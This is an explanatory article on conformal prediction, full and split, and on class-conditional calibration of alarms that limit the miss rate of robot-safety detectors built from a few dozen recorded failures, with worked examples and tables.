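# Full conformal prediction without a hold-out set, and its use when unsafe examples are scarce

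## How conformal prediction turns ranks into a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers rather than a single best guess. The set contains the true answer with at least the probability the user chose in advance, such as 90%. The method works with any predictive model, good or bad, and assumes only that the order of the data carries no information. Most other methods that offer such a probability assume something about how the data are distributed, for example that measurements follow a bell curve. Researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s.

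Conformal prediction can be used to build an alarm that sounds when a robot is becoming unsafe. Engineers often cannot write down a rule for what counts as unsafe, so they have to build the alarm from examples. Unsafe examples are scarce, either because a person has to label them by hand or because the robot seldom fails. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had people watch a robot's runs and stop each one when it became unsafe. They designed their method to work with about 25 unsafe examples. An alarm threshold picked by eye might catch all 25 and still miss a good share of later failures. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the expected share of failures it misses stays below a level the user picks.

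### Scores, coverage and exchangeability

The method starts from a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the less a point resembles a reference set of data. For the alarm, the reference set is the recorded failures, and the score could be the distance from the robot's current state to the nearest of them, so a low score is worrying. When the task is to predict a quantity, the usual score is the gap between a value and the model's prediction. For a choice among labels, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of the model's estimated probability with its sign reversed, so that improbable labels score high.

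In each case the predicted set consists of every candidate whose score is at or below a threshold. Coverage is the probability that a new point, or its true label, falls in that set. The user chooses a tolerable error rate ε, and the target coverage is 1 − ε.

Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, distinguish a prediction set's validity, meaning that it contains the truth as often as promised, from its efficiency, meaning that it is small enough to be informative. Validity is guaranteed for any score, but efficiency depends on choosing the score well. An alarm designed to catch 90% of failures will still do so with a poor score, but it may sound on almost every input.

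The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that for any set of values that might turn up, every ordering is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but so are some dependent data. In a shuffled deck of cards, for example, the last card can be worked out from the others, yet every order is equally probable. *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists* (Paul and Schaffer, 2024) gives an example from economics, in which repeated observations of one person or firm all contain the same fixed but unknown component. This shared component makes the observations dependent, but they are still exchangeable. The basic method needs modification for time series such as a temperature record that drifts upwards, because the latest reading is more likely than the others to be the highest.

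### The rank argument

Suppose we have N old scores and one new score, all exchangeable, and assume for now that no two are equal. Every ordering of the N + 1 scores is equally probable, so when we sort them from smallest to largest, the new score has probability 1/(N + 1) of taking each rank.

Now pick a whole number k from 1 to N and look at the k-th smallest of the old scores. The new score lies below it exactly when fewer than k old scores lie below the new one, that is, when the new score ranks k-th or lower among all N + 1. There are k such ranks, so

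Pr(new score ≤ k-th smallest old score) = k / (N + 1).

For coverage of at least 1 − ε, k/(N + 1) must be at least 1 − ε. The smallest whole number that achieves this is

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is then the k-th smallest old score. The distribution of the scores has dropped out of the calculation, because the argument uses only their ranks. The probability does, however, refer to the drawing of all N + 1 scores together, the old ones included.

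In a worked example, Paul and Schaffer draw ten numbers from a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and want an upper bound on an eleventh draw with at least 50% coverage. The score is the number itself. Half of 11 is 5.5, which rounds up to 6, so the bound is the sixth smallest of the ten numbers, 101.15. An eleventh draw falls at or below the sixth smallest with probability 6/11, or about 55%. For 90% coverage, 90% of 11 is 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the bound would be the largest of the ten, about 116.9. Neither calculation uses the fact that the numbers came from a bell curve.

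The N + 1 in the formula matters most when N is small. With ten scores, the probability that a new score falls at or below the ninth smallest is only 9/11, or 82%, even though nine of the ten existing scores do. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains the correction intuitively. Ideally, one would take the k-th smallest of all N + 1 scores, but the last score is still unknown. Treating it as infinite is cautious, because no other value would give a higher threshold. The k-th smallest of the N + 1 scores is then the k-th smallest of the original N, as long as k is no larger than N.

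Ties can only raise coverage. Suppose a random draw decides the order of any equal scores. The new score is again equally likely to take each rank, and whenever it ranks k-th or lower, it is still no larger than the k-th smallest old score. It may also equal that score while ranking higher, so "equals" in the equation above becomes "at least". The effect appears in 19 counts reproduced by Shafer and Vovk, which students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber obtained in 1900 by drawing balls from an urn. For 50% coverage, k is 10, and the tenth smallest count is 17. Because five of the 19 counts equal 17, "at most 17" includes 12 of them rather than 10.

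Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage exceeds 1 − ε by at most 1/(N + 1) plus the probability that the new score ties with an old one. In the worst case, the score gives every point the same value and the predicted set contains everything.

The set can also contain everything when there is too little data. If ε is smaller than 1/(N + 1), the formula gives k = N + 1, but there are only N old scores. By convention, the threshold is then infinite, so an alarm for unsafe states would go off in every state. With ten old scores, a new one exceeds them all with probability 1/11, or about 9%, so even the largest of the ten is too low for a 95% threshold. The table gives k and, for scores without ties, the exact coverage.

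| Old scores (N) | ε = 20% | ε = 10% | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | k = 9, 81.8% | k = 10, 90.9% | infinite threshold | infinite threshold |
| 25 | k = 21, 80.8% | k = 24, 92.3% | k = 25, 96.2% | infinite threshold |
| 50 | k = 41, 80.4% | k = 46, 90.2% | k = 49, 96.1% | infinite threshold |
| 99 | k = 80, 80.0% | k = 90, 90.0% | k = 95, 95.0% | k = 99, 99.0% |

A finite threshold therefore requires at least 9 old scores for an error rate of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. These minimums are the same for any choice of score because they depend only on the ranks.

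### Split conformal prediction

The argument so far has assumed exchangeable scores, but exchangeable data do not always produce them. Most useful scores depend on a model fitted to data. If we use the same points to fit the model and to set the threshold, the model has adapted to those points but not to the new one. Their scores therefore tend to be lower than the new point's, which makes the threshold too low.

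The alarm that measures distance to the nearest recorded failure is an extreme case. If the designer scores the recorded failures against the full collection, each one is at distance zero from itself, so all N scores and the threshold are zero. The alarm then sounds only when a past failure repeats exactly.

Milder versions of this problem are harder to notice. Suppose the score is a point's distance from the average of N independent old points. Only the old points have pulled that average towards themselves. If a single point has variance σ², an old point's deviation from the average has variance σ²(1 − 1/N), while the new point's has variance σ²(1 + 1/N). With ten old points, these are 0.9σ² and 1.1σ². *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) attributes the general difficulty to asymmetry, because an average that leaves out the last variable does not treat all the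 variables alike, so quantities built from it are not, in general, exchangeable.

Split conformal prediction, also called inductive, avoids the problem by setting some data aside. It has three steps:

1. Divide the data into two parts and fit the score on one of them.
2. Apply the fitted score to every point in the other part, the calibration set, and take the k-th smallest result as the threshold. N in the formula for k now counts only the calibration points.
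3. Score each new candidate and include it in the predicted set if its score is at or below the threshold.

After the first step, the score is a fixed function. It was fitted without the calibration points or the new point, so if those points are exchangeable, their scores are too, and the rank argument still applies. Full conformal prediction, the transductive form, instead treats all points alike by including the candidate point in the fit with the others.

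*Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, 2002), which introduced the split form, proves the guarantee by treating the calibration points and the new point as generated in two stages. The first stage produces the values as an unordered collection, and the second picks one of the possible orderings, all equally probable. An error occurs only if the new point's score is among the largest few in the collection, and the random ordering alone keeps the probability of that at or below ε. The bound therefore holds for any collection of values and any distribution that produced them.

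### Early history

The full form came first. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) wanted to attach a measure of confidence to the output of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Its boundary depends on only a few training points, called support vectors. "Transduction" means reasoning directly from known cases to a new case, without first forming a general rule.

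To classify a new point, they added it to the training data twice, once under each of the two labels, and refitted the machine each time. Suppose that under one label the new point becomes a support vector, and that support vectors make up 5% of the points in that fit. If that label were correct, the new point would be no more likely than any other to be among the 5%. They therefore predicted the other label with an "incertitude" of 5%, or a confidence of 95%. This is a coarse form of the rank argument, in which the score takes only two values.

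They tested it on handwritten digits, telling 2s from 7s with 800 training examples and 100 test examples. Their algorithm made five errors and left one case undecided, while the ordinary support vector machine made one error. They say that seeking the most confident prediction partly conflicts with seeking the fewest mistakes. They then combined the ordinary machine's predictions with their own confidence measure.

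In *Machine learning* (2025), a republication of his 1996 inaugural lecture, Gammerman presents an early version of the same procedure and says it led to conformal predictors. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory systematically in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005, second edition 2022), which Gammerman calls its most definitive exposition. The underlying mathematics is older, and Angelopoulos and colleagues connect the method with work on tolerance regions and rank tests in the 1940s and 1950s.

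The split form was developed to reduce computation. In the 1996 lecture, Gammerman had hoped that transduction would save computation, since it predicts without first finding a general rule. In practice it needed more, because, as Papadopoulos and colleagues noted, all the calculations had to be restarted for every test example. Their split version fits the model once and runs almost as fast as the model alone, with what they called "some loss" in the quality of the confidence values.

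Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the method on Boston house prices, using 382 examples to fit the model, 99 to calibrate it and 25 to test it, and repeated this over 100 different divisions of the data. The score was the absolute difference between the actual and predicted price. Intervals with a 90% target contained the true price between 93.6% and 97.7% of the time, depending on the variant of the model, and those with a 99% target contained it between 98.8% and 99.6% of the time. A calibration set of 99 is also the smallest that allows a finite threshold at a 1% error rate. The researchers could set aside that many examples and still have 382 for fitting, but a developer with 25 recorded failures has to split those 25 between fitting and calibration.

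## How full conformal prediction fits and calibrates on the same data

Full conformal prediction uses every recorded point both to fit the score and to set the threshold, so it needs no hold-out set. The fit also includes the new point, so it adapts to that point as much as to the recorded ones, and their scores stay comparable. Because the new point's value is unknown, the procedure tries each possible value in turn and keeps those for which the new point's score does not stand out from the others.

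### The procedure

We start with N old points, a tolerable error rate ε and a rule for scoring a point against a set of data. For each candidate value of the new point, we then do the following:

1. Add the candidate to the old points, which makes an augmented set of N + 1 points.
2. Score every point in the augmented set by the same rule. This usually means fitting a model again.
3. Find the k-th smallest score among the N old points, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up, as before.
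4. Keep the candidate if its own score is at or below that value.

The prediction set is all the candidates we keep. In the split method the threshold is one fixed number, but in the full method it changes with the candidate, because each candidate changes the fit and therefore the scores of the old points.

Shafer and Vovk write the last two steps differently, but their version always keeps the same candidates. They count how many of the N + 1 scores are at least as high as the candidate's, including the candidate's own, and divide by N + 1. The result is the conformal p-value, and they keep the candidate if its p-value exceeds ε. A low p-value means that the candidate looks unlike the old data.

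If the new point can take any numerical value, we cannot test every candidate. For simple scores we can solve for the limits with algebra, and otherwise we can test a grid of values. Paul and Schaffer use a grid for the ten numbers in their example, with a coverage target of 50%. Their score is a number's value minus the mean of all eleven numbers. Adding the candidate 93 gives a mean of 98.21, so 93 scores −5.21. They keep 93 because its score is below the threshold of 2.94, the sixth smallest of the old scores. They keep every whole number up to 101 and reject 102, which scores 2.98 against a threshold of 2.12. This agrees with the earlier bound of 101.15, for which the score was the number itself, because subtracting the same mean from all eleven numbers does not change their order.

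Step 2 doesn't specify whether the set we score a point against includes that point. Leave-one-out scoring compares each point with the other N, while whole-set scoring compares it with all N + 1, including itself. Feldman and colleagues use leave-one-out scores for their robot alarm and mention whole-set scoring as an alternative. Both are valid because each applies the same rule to every point.

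When the score is distance from the mean, it makes no difference whether the mean includes the point being scored. A point's distance from the mean of all N + 1 points is N/(N + 1) times its distance from the mean of the others, and multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their ranks. With other scores, including the point and leaving it out can give very different prediction regions. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), which describes a software library for conformal prediction, gives both formulas and says that the better choice depends on the case.

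### A four-number example

Suppose the old data are 2, 4, 5 and 9, and we accept an error rate of 20%. Each number's score is its distance from the mean of all five numbers, including the candidate. With N = 4, k = 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the threshold is the largest of the four old scores.

| Candidate | Mean of all five | Scores of 2, 4, 5 and 9 | Candidate's score | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.6 | 1.6, 0.4, 1.4, 5.4 | 5.6 | no |
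| 0 | 4 | 2, 0, 1, 5 | 4 | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 3, 1, 0, 4 | 0 | yes |
| 10 | 6 | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 4 | yes |
| 11 | 6.2 | 4.2, 2.2, 1.2, 2.8 | 4.8 | no |

To find the exact limits, call the candidate y. The old numbers add up to 20, so the mean of all five is (20 + y)/5. The candidate's score is then

|y − (20 + y)/5| = 4|y − 5|/5.

Among the old numbers, the one farthest from the mean must be either the smallest or the largest, so only two of the old scores can set the threshold:

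- The score of 2 is |y + 10|/5.
- The score of 9 is |y − 25|/5.

When y is above 7.5, the point 2 has a larger score than the point 9, so we keep y if 4(y − 5) ≤ y + 10, which gives y ≤ 10. When y is below 7.5, the point 9 has the larger score. We keep every y from 5 to 7.5, and we keep a y below 5 if 4(5 − y) ≤ 25 − y, which gives y ≥ −5/3. The prediction set therefore runs from about −1.67 to 10.

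This set extends further below the old mean of 5 than above it because a low candidate pulls the mean away from 9, which was already the most distant number, and so raises the threshold. A high candidate pulls the mean away from 2, which started out closer.

A simpler approach would be to fit the mean to the four old numbers alone and reuse their distances from it. The mean is 5, the distances are 3, 1, 0 and 4, and the largest distance gives an interval from 1 to 9. This interval is narrower but has no guarantee.

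The split method has a guarantee, but four numbers are too few for it to be useful here. If we fit the mean on two of them and calibrate on the other two, k is 80% of 3, or 2.4, which rounds up to 3. There are only two calibration scores, so the threshold is infinite and the predicted set is the whole number line. A finite threshold at this error rate requires at least four calibration points, which would leave none for fitting the mean.

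Full conformal prediction can give intervals no wider than those from methods with stronger assumptions. Shafer and Vovk apply the same score to Czuber's 19 counts with an error rate of 5% and get a region from 10 to about 23.8. Since the counts are whole numbers, the prediction is 10 to 23. Ronald Fisher's classical interval, which assumes that the data follow a bell curve, gives the same range.

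### Why the guarantee holds

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives two conditions under which the predicted set contains the new point's true value with probability at least 1 − ε. The N + 1 points must be exchangeable, and the score must be symmetric, meaning that it does not change when we reorder the reference data. Distance from the mean and distance to the nearest neighbour are both symmetric. If the score comes from a fitted model, the fitting procedure must return the same model for every ordering of the data.

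The proof, which Angelopoulos and colleagues give in full, only needs to cover the case where the candidate equals the true value. This is because the predicted set contains the true value exactly when we keep that candidate. The scores of other candidates affect the size of the set but not whether it contains the true value. When the candidate equals the true value, the augmented set consists of N + 1 exchangeable points.

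Let z₁, …, z_{N+1} be these points, D the whole set, and s(zᵢ; D) the score of point i. Because the score is symmetric, s(zᵢ; D) doesn't depend on the order of the points in D, so shuffling the points shuffles their scores in the same way without changing their values. Every ordering of the points is equally probable, so every ordering of the scores is too. The same reasoning applies to leave-one-out scores, with D replaced by the points other than zᵢ.

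The rank argument now applies to the scores, so the new score is at or below the k-th smallest old score with probability at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε by the choice of k.

Suppose the fifth number in the example is 0, so the five numbers are 0, 2, 4, 5 and 9. If they are exchangeable, each was equally likely to come last. Their mean is 4 whichever came last, so the full method always gives them the same five scores. If we instead reuse the residuals of the other four numbers, the interval depends on which number came last.

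| Number that came last | Its distance from 4 | Does the full method cover it? | Interval from the other four alone | Does that interval cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | yes | 1 to 9 | no |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0 to 9 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | yes | −1 to 9 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | yes | −1.5 to 9 | yes |
| 9 | 5 | no | 0 to 5.5 | no |

The full method covers the last number in four of the five cases, which matches the guaranteed 80%. Reusing the residuals covers it in only three. For some other sets of five numbers, reusing the residuals also covers four cases, but the full method covers at least four for every set.

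### Scores that depend on the order of the data

A small change to the score can break the proof. Suppose we measure each number's distance from the first number in the list instead of from the mean. If the first number is 2, the existing numbers have scores of 0, 2, 3 and 7, so the predicted set runs from −5 to 9. The first number is at distance zero from itself, so it always has the lowest score. If there are no ties, the new number's score is equally likely to take any of the four remaining ranks. It is the highest with probability 1/4 rather than 1/5, so coverage falls to 75%.

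Without symmetry, the scores are not exchangeable, even though the data still are. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) identifies the step that fails, which is turning a probability about which point came last into a probability about which score came last.

There are often good reasons to use the order of the data. For example, *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) notes that a forecaster might put more weight on recent observations, discard everything before the latest sudden change, or predict each value partly from the one before it.

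If a training algorithm depends on the order of the examples, shuffling the data before the fit restores symmetry. Shafer and Vovk recommend this for support vector machine software that uses the order. Randomness within the training procedure is also acceptable. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, count stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model on a few randomly chosen examples at a time, as symmetric if it draws all the points with equal probability.

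A full shuffle destroys any useful information in the order of the data. Barber and colleagues instead swap the new point with one point picked at random and leave the others in place. This recovers the guarantee for exchangeable data. They warn that the swap may make predictions much less accurate when the model relies heavily on the most recent observation.

Split conformal prediction automatically meets the symmetry condition because its score is fixed before calibration begins. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore treat it as a special case of full conformal prediction in which the score does not depend on the augmented set.

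### Leaving the new point out of the fit

Reusing the residuals of a model fitted only to the old data also breaks symmetry, because the fit includes every point except the last. Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber (2026), in *Approximating full conformal prediction*, call this "deletion" and say it often causes severe undercoverage. The loss of coverage depends on how closely the model adapts to its data, which is only a little for a mean, while a flexible model may reproduce every old point exactly.

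The nearest-neighbour score fits the existing data perfectly if we let each point match itself. This is why the alarm described earlier sounded only at exact repeats of past failures. For the four numbers, the predicted set would contain only 2, 4, 5 and 9. If the data come from a continuous distribution, a new number has probability zero of equalling any of them.

Adding the candidate to the set does not solve this problem on its own. The candidate then matches itself too, all five scores are zero, and we keep every candidate. The result is valid but useless. If we add the candidate and also use leave-one-out scores, the predicted set runs from −2 to 13. (For this particular score, a threshold computed in advance gives the same set without any refitting.)

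Leave-one-out scores may not be enough without the candidate, even though no point influences its own prediction. This method scores each old point with a model fitted to the other old points, and the new point with a model fitted to all the old points. In the example, the old numbers are 4, 1.33, 0 and 5.33 away from the mean of the other three. The largest distance gives an interval of 5 plus or minus 5.33, or about −0.33 to 10.33.

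The comparison is still slightly unequal because we measure the new number against a mean of four numbers and each old one against a mean of three. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) attributes the approach's lack of a general guarantee to this one-observation difference.

The difference can matter a great deal in the worst case. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, construct an example in which coverage is zero. In a simplified version with four old points, the true value is always 0. The model predicts 0 for any input in its training data, and for any other input it predicts the number of points in its training data. There are three ways to use it:

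- **Reusing the residuals.** The model fits all four old points perfectly, so the threshold is zero. It predicts 4 for the new point, and the interval contains only the number 4.
- **Leave-one-out scores without the candidate.** Each model fitted to three points predicts 3 for the point left out, so the threshold is 3. The model fitted to all four predicts 4 for the new point, which gives an interval from 1 to 7. This also misses 0.
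- **Leave-one-out scores with the candidate.** Every prediction now comes from a model fitted to four points, so every prediction is 4. The old scores are all 4, and the predicted set runs from 0 to 8, which contains the true value.

On three real data sets with a 90% target, Barber and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores computed without the candidate gave coverage extremely close to 90%, while reusing the residuals fell short in some settings. In their simulations, though, the leave-one-out approach could have extremely poor coverage for ordinary least-squares regression when there were about as many input variables as data points. A data set of a few dozen recorded failures, each described by many measurements, can easily meet this condition.

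### Testing each label in turn

When there are only a few possible labels, we can test each one directly, as Gammerman and colleagues did with their handwritten 2s and 7s. *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (2021) describes the procedure as a series of hypothesis tests, one for each label, and the predicted set contains the labels we do not reject. The learning algorithm has to run once per label for every new case, and this refitting is the method's main practical drawback.

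Shafer and Vovk work through an example with two species of iris, *setosa* and *versicolor*. They know the species and sepal length of 24 plants and want to classify a 25th, which has a sepal length of 6.8. Their score for a plant is its distance to the nearest plant of the same species divided by its distance to the nearest plant of the other species.

The first hypothesis is that the new plant is *setosa*. The nearest other *setosa* differs by 1.3 in sepal length and the nearest *versicolor* by 0.1, so the score is the ratio of the two, 13. Only one of the other 24 plants scores at least as high, so the p-value, which also counts the new plant, is 2/25, or 8%. If the new plant is *versicolor*, the ratio is reversed and the score is 0.077. Eight of the 25 scores are at least that high, so the p-value is 32%.

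At an error rate of 8%, Shafer and Vovk reject *setosa* and correctly predict *versicolor*. At 5%, they cannot reject either species, so the prediction is uninformative. At one third, they reject both, so the predicted set is empty and certainly wrong, which the guarantee allows up to a third of the time. They treat an empty set as a sign that the plant is unusual for either species, and recommend reporting the highest p-value of any label alongside the prediction. They call this value the prediction's credibility, and here it is 32%.

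They also repeated the test on 1,000 random samples of 25 plants, with a coverage target of 92%. With the nearest-neighbour score, the predicted set contained the right species 959 times, but it narrowed the choice to that species alone only 164 times. A score based on the distance from each species' average sepal length contained the right species 918 times and singled it out 441 times. The second score produces fewer ties, which brings coverage closer to the target, and makes better use of *versicolor*'s usually longer sepals.

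The iris example also shows why the full method is called transductive, which means that it never produces one general rule. With the species-average score, the *setosa* average is 5.06 when the 25th plant is counted as *setosa* and 4.94 when it is not. Each label therefore has its own fit, and a 26th plant would require new fits for both labels.

The alarm for unsafe states needs only one test per state. Feldman and colleagues test the hypothesis that the robot's current state comes from the same distribution as the recorded failures. The alarm sounds unless the test rejects that hypothesis.

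## Guaranteeing a miss rate from a handful of failures

An alarm's miss rate is the probability that it gives no alert when the situation is unsafe, and its false alarm rate is the probability that it gives one when the situation is safe. Conformal prediction can limit either rate, depending on which examples are used to set the threshold. To limit misses, we use only the unsafe examples. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023; first circulated in 2021) seems to have introduced this idea to robotics.

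### Why safe examples stay out of the calibration

The suspected unsafe region, written C(ε), is the set of states in which the calibrated alarm sounds. The alarm catches a new unsafe state if the state falls inside this region and misses it otherwise, so the miss rate is one minus the coverage of unsafe states. Coverage of at least 1 − ε therefore means

Pr(no alert, given that the situation is unsafe) ≤ ε.

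Without the words "given that the situation is unsafe", ε would limit the average error rate over all situations. Most situations are safe, so an alarm could meet that target while missing every failure.

Suppose we have 1,000 labelled states, of which 20 are unsafe, and a classifier that estimates the probability of each label. We give each state a score, which is higher when the classifier assigns a lower probability to the correct label. If we calibrate on all 1,000 scores with a coverage target of 95%, the threshold is the 951st smallest score, which leaves 49 scores above it. If the classifier is bad at recognising unsafe states, all 20 of them can easily be among those 49. The predicted sets then contain the correct label for 95% of the states, but leave out "unsafe" for every unsafe state.

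*Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, gives a milder example. A handwritten 5 is harder to recognise than a 0, so at a 95% confidence level the error rate for 5s can be well above 5% even when the average over all digits meets the 5% target.

Class-conditional calibration solves the problem by giving each class its own threshold. The rule for the threshold is the same, except that N counts only the examples of that class, and each label is tested against the threshold for its class. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) treats this as a special case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which can also divide the data by other categories.

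*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) sets out the version with two classes. Applied to the labels "safe" and "unsafe", it allows two different alarms:

- An alarm that sounds whenever the set contains "unsafe" misses at most a share ε of failures. Its threshold comes from the unsafe examples.
- An alarm that sounds whenever the set leaves out "safe" goes off in at most a share ε of safe situations. Its threshold comes from the safe examples.

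The two alarms can disagree, because a prediction set may contain both labels or neither. Luo et al. and Feldman et al. both build the first kind of alarm.

Class-conditional calibration also works with full conformal prediction. For each candidate label, Angelopoulos and colleagues compare the new point's score only with the scores of points that have the same label. Safe examples can still help fit the score, but they are excluded from the ranking that sets the threshold.

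### When failures become more or less common

The limit on the miss rate still holds even if a robot fails in half of its test runs but in only one run out of a hundred once it is at work. When a new situation is unsafe, the rank argument applies to it and the N recorded unsafe examples together, provided these N + 1 are exchangeable. The calculation does not use the number of safe examples. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) states the general condition that the data must be exchangeable within each class.

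A threshold set on both classes together has no such protection. For example, a detector that errs on 40% of unsafe situations and 3% of safe ones has an overall error rate of 4.9% when 5% of situations are unsafe, which is within a 5% target. If the unsafe share rises to 20%, the overall error rate becomes 10.4%, although the detector has not changed. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) develops a correction for ordinary conformal sets when class proportions change in this way.

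Luo and colleagues point out that developers can therefore concentrate on collecting unsafe situations, even if this makes them far more common in the data than in use. They simulated this by deleting safe examples, and their alarm's performance did not change noticeably. Future failures must still resemble the recorded ones, because a new kind of failure breaks exchangeability within the unsafe class.

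### How few failures are enough

Only the recorded failures now count toward the minimum number of scores needed for a finite threshold. With N failures, the lowest miss rate we can guarantee without sounding the alarm in every situation is 1/(N + 1).

We can partly get around this floor by tossing a coin. Suppose we have nine failures and want a miss rate of 5%. If the coin lands heads, we give an alert whatever the score, and otherwise we use the detector with the 10% miss rate. The overall miss rate is then 5%, but at least half of all safe situations produce an alert.

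Luo and colleagues prove that no rule of this type can do better. In our notation, the false alarm rate of an alarm with a guaranteed miss rate of ε is at least

1 − (1 + N)ε.

The paper's T is our N. The proof covers rules that use only the order of the scores. With a fixed probability γ, such a rule decides whether to alert based only on how many recorded failures score higher than the new situation. With probability 1 − γ, it alerts regardless of that count.

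For an unsafe situation, all N + 1 possible counts are equally likely. If the rule is silent for at least one of them, its miss rate is at least γ/(N + 1), so γ can be at most (N + 1)ε. The rule alerts unconditionally with probability 1 − γ, whether the situation is safe or unsafe, so its false alarm rate is at least 1 − γ, which is at least 1 − (N + 1)ε. Luo and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the same bound holds for rules that use the actual values of the scores.

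| Recorded failures (N) | Lowest miss rate without constant alerts or coin tosses | Least possible false alarm rate at a 5% miss rate | Least possible false alarm rate at a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 19 | 5% | 0% | 80% |
| 25 | 3.8% | 0% | 74% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0% | 49% |
| 99 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

A zero in the table means only that the number of failures no longer forces false alarms. The number of false alarms then depends on how much the scores of safe and unsafe situations overlap. If the two kinds of situation had identical scores, the scores could not distinguish them even with unlimited data.

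Having more failures than the minimum helps. Luo and colleagues found in practice that about 1.5/ε − 1 unsafe examples, or about 30 for a 5% miss rate, were enough to keep the false alarm rate low. Even then, the threshold is the highest recorded score, so one untypical or wrongly labelled failure can raise it and cause many false alarms. With 39 failures, k is 38, so the threshold is the second-highest score and the most extreme failure no longer sets it.

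The minimum also limits how finely we can divide the failures. A developer with 50 recorded failures might want a separate guarantee for each of five kinds of failure, such as collisions and dropped objects. With ten examples of each, the lowest miss rate we can guarantee for any one kind is 1/11, or about 9%, compared with about 2% for all 50 together.

Medical diagnosis has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes*, Papaioannou, Jäger and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 1,000 diagnoses in the largest case, some of them very rare. They calibrated each diagnosis separately where the data allowed and otherwise grouped it with medically related ones. Coverage of the rare diagnoses improved, but their formal guarantee applies to the group rather than to each diagnosis in it.

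### Driver alerts and robot grasping

Luo and colleagues start from a system that already predicts what will happen next. From each prediction they compute a safety score, such as the expected distance to the nearest car. It serves as the nonconformity score, since a high value means that the situation looks unlike the recorded dangerous ones. The alarm then works as follows:

1. Compute the predicted safety score for every recorded situation that turned out to be unsafe.
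2. Compute the same score for the new situation and find its rank among the unsafe ones, breaking ties at random.
3. Give an alert unless the new situation looks safer than nearly all of the recorded unsafe ones.

The predictor is fitted to other data, so every recorded failure can be used for calibration. This is split conformal prediction where fitting the score uses none of the failures.

The driver-alert experiment used Trajectron++, an existing model that predicts how road users will move. A situation counted as unsafe if another road user came within a set distance of the car, which is much more common than a crash. The distance was weighted so that road users in the car's direction of travel counted as closer.

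The data came from two public collections of driving scenes. The nuScenes collection has 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long, and the Lyft collection has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. Movements within one scene are related, so the researchers took only one trajectory from each. This left 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration in nuScenes and about 50 in Lyft.

The results are averages over 100 random divisions of the data. The miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit and within one or two percentage points of the target. On nuScenes, the false alarm rate was generally well below 1%.

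The second test concerned a robot that picks up objects. The safety score was an existing neural network's estimate of the probability that a grasp would succeed. With a target miss rate of 5%, the alarm missed 5% of failed grasps and sounded for 11% of successful ones. With a 10% target, it missed 10% of failed grasps and sounded for 4% of successful ones.

Luo and colleagues then replaced part of the score with random noise. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false alarm rate increased with the amount of noise, reaching between 90% and 95% when the score was pure noise. We should expect this because a random score has the same distribution in safe and unsafe situations, so an alarm that catches 95% of failures must also sound in 95% of safe situations.

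A low miss rate does not ensure that most alerts are genuine, because that also depends on how common failures are. The grasping alarm, for example, misses 5% of failures and gives false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. If half of 1,000 grasps fail, it gives 475 correct alerts and 55 false ones. If only ten fail, it gives about nine or ten correct alerts and 109 false ones, so more than nine in ten alerts are false even though the miss rate is the same.

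### From single states to whole runs

An alarm checks the robot's state many times during a run, and consecutive states are closely related. Feldman and colleagues still obtain a guarantee for the whole run by recording only one state from each failed run, the error state, in which the run first became unsafe. N is therefore the number of failed runs.

Their proof takes three steps:

1. Every run stops as soon as it becomes unsafe, so the last state of a failed run is its error state.
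2. If the alarm was silent throughout the run, it was also silent at the error state.
3. The new error state is exchangeable with the N recorded ones, so the probability of silence there is at most ε.

The probability that a failed run ends without an alert is therefore at most ε. This bound needs no correction for the length of the run, because checking earlier states can only add chances for an alert. However, a long safe run is more likely to produce a false alarm than a short one, because more states are checked.

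An alert at the error state itself counts as a success, even if it comes too late to help. To get earlier warnings, Feldman and colleagues suggest that the person labelling the runs stop them when danger seems imminent, or that developers mark a state several time steps before the failure as the error state. The guarantee then applies to alerts raised at or before that earlier point.

A developer may care more about how often the robot will fail without warning than about the share of failures missed. Let β be the base failure rate, the probability that a run becomes unsafe. Multiplying it by the limit on the miss rate gives

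Pr(a run becomes unsafe without warning) ≤ εβ.

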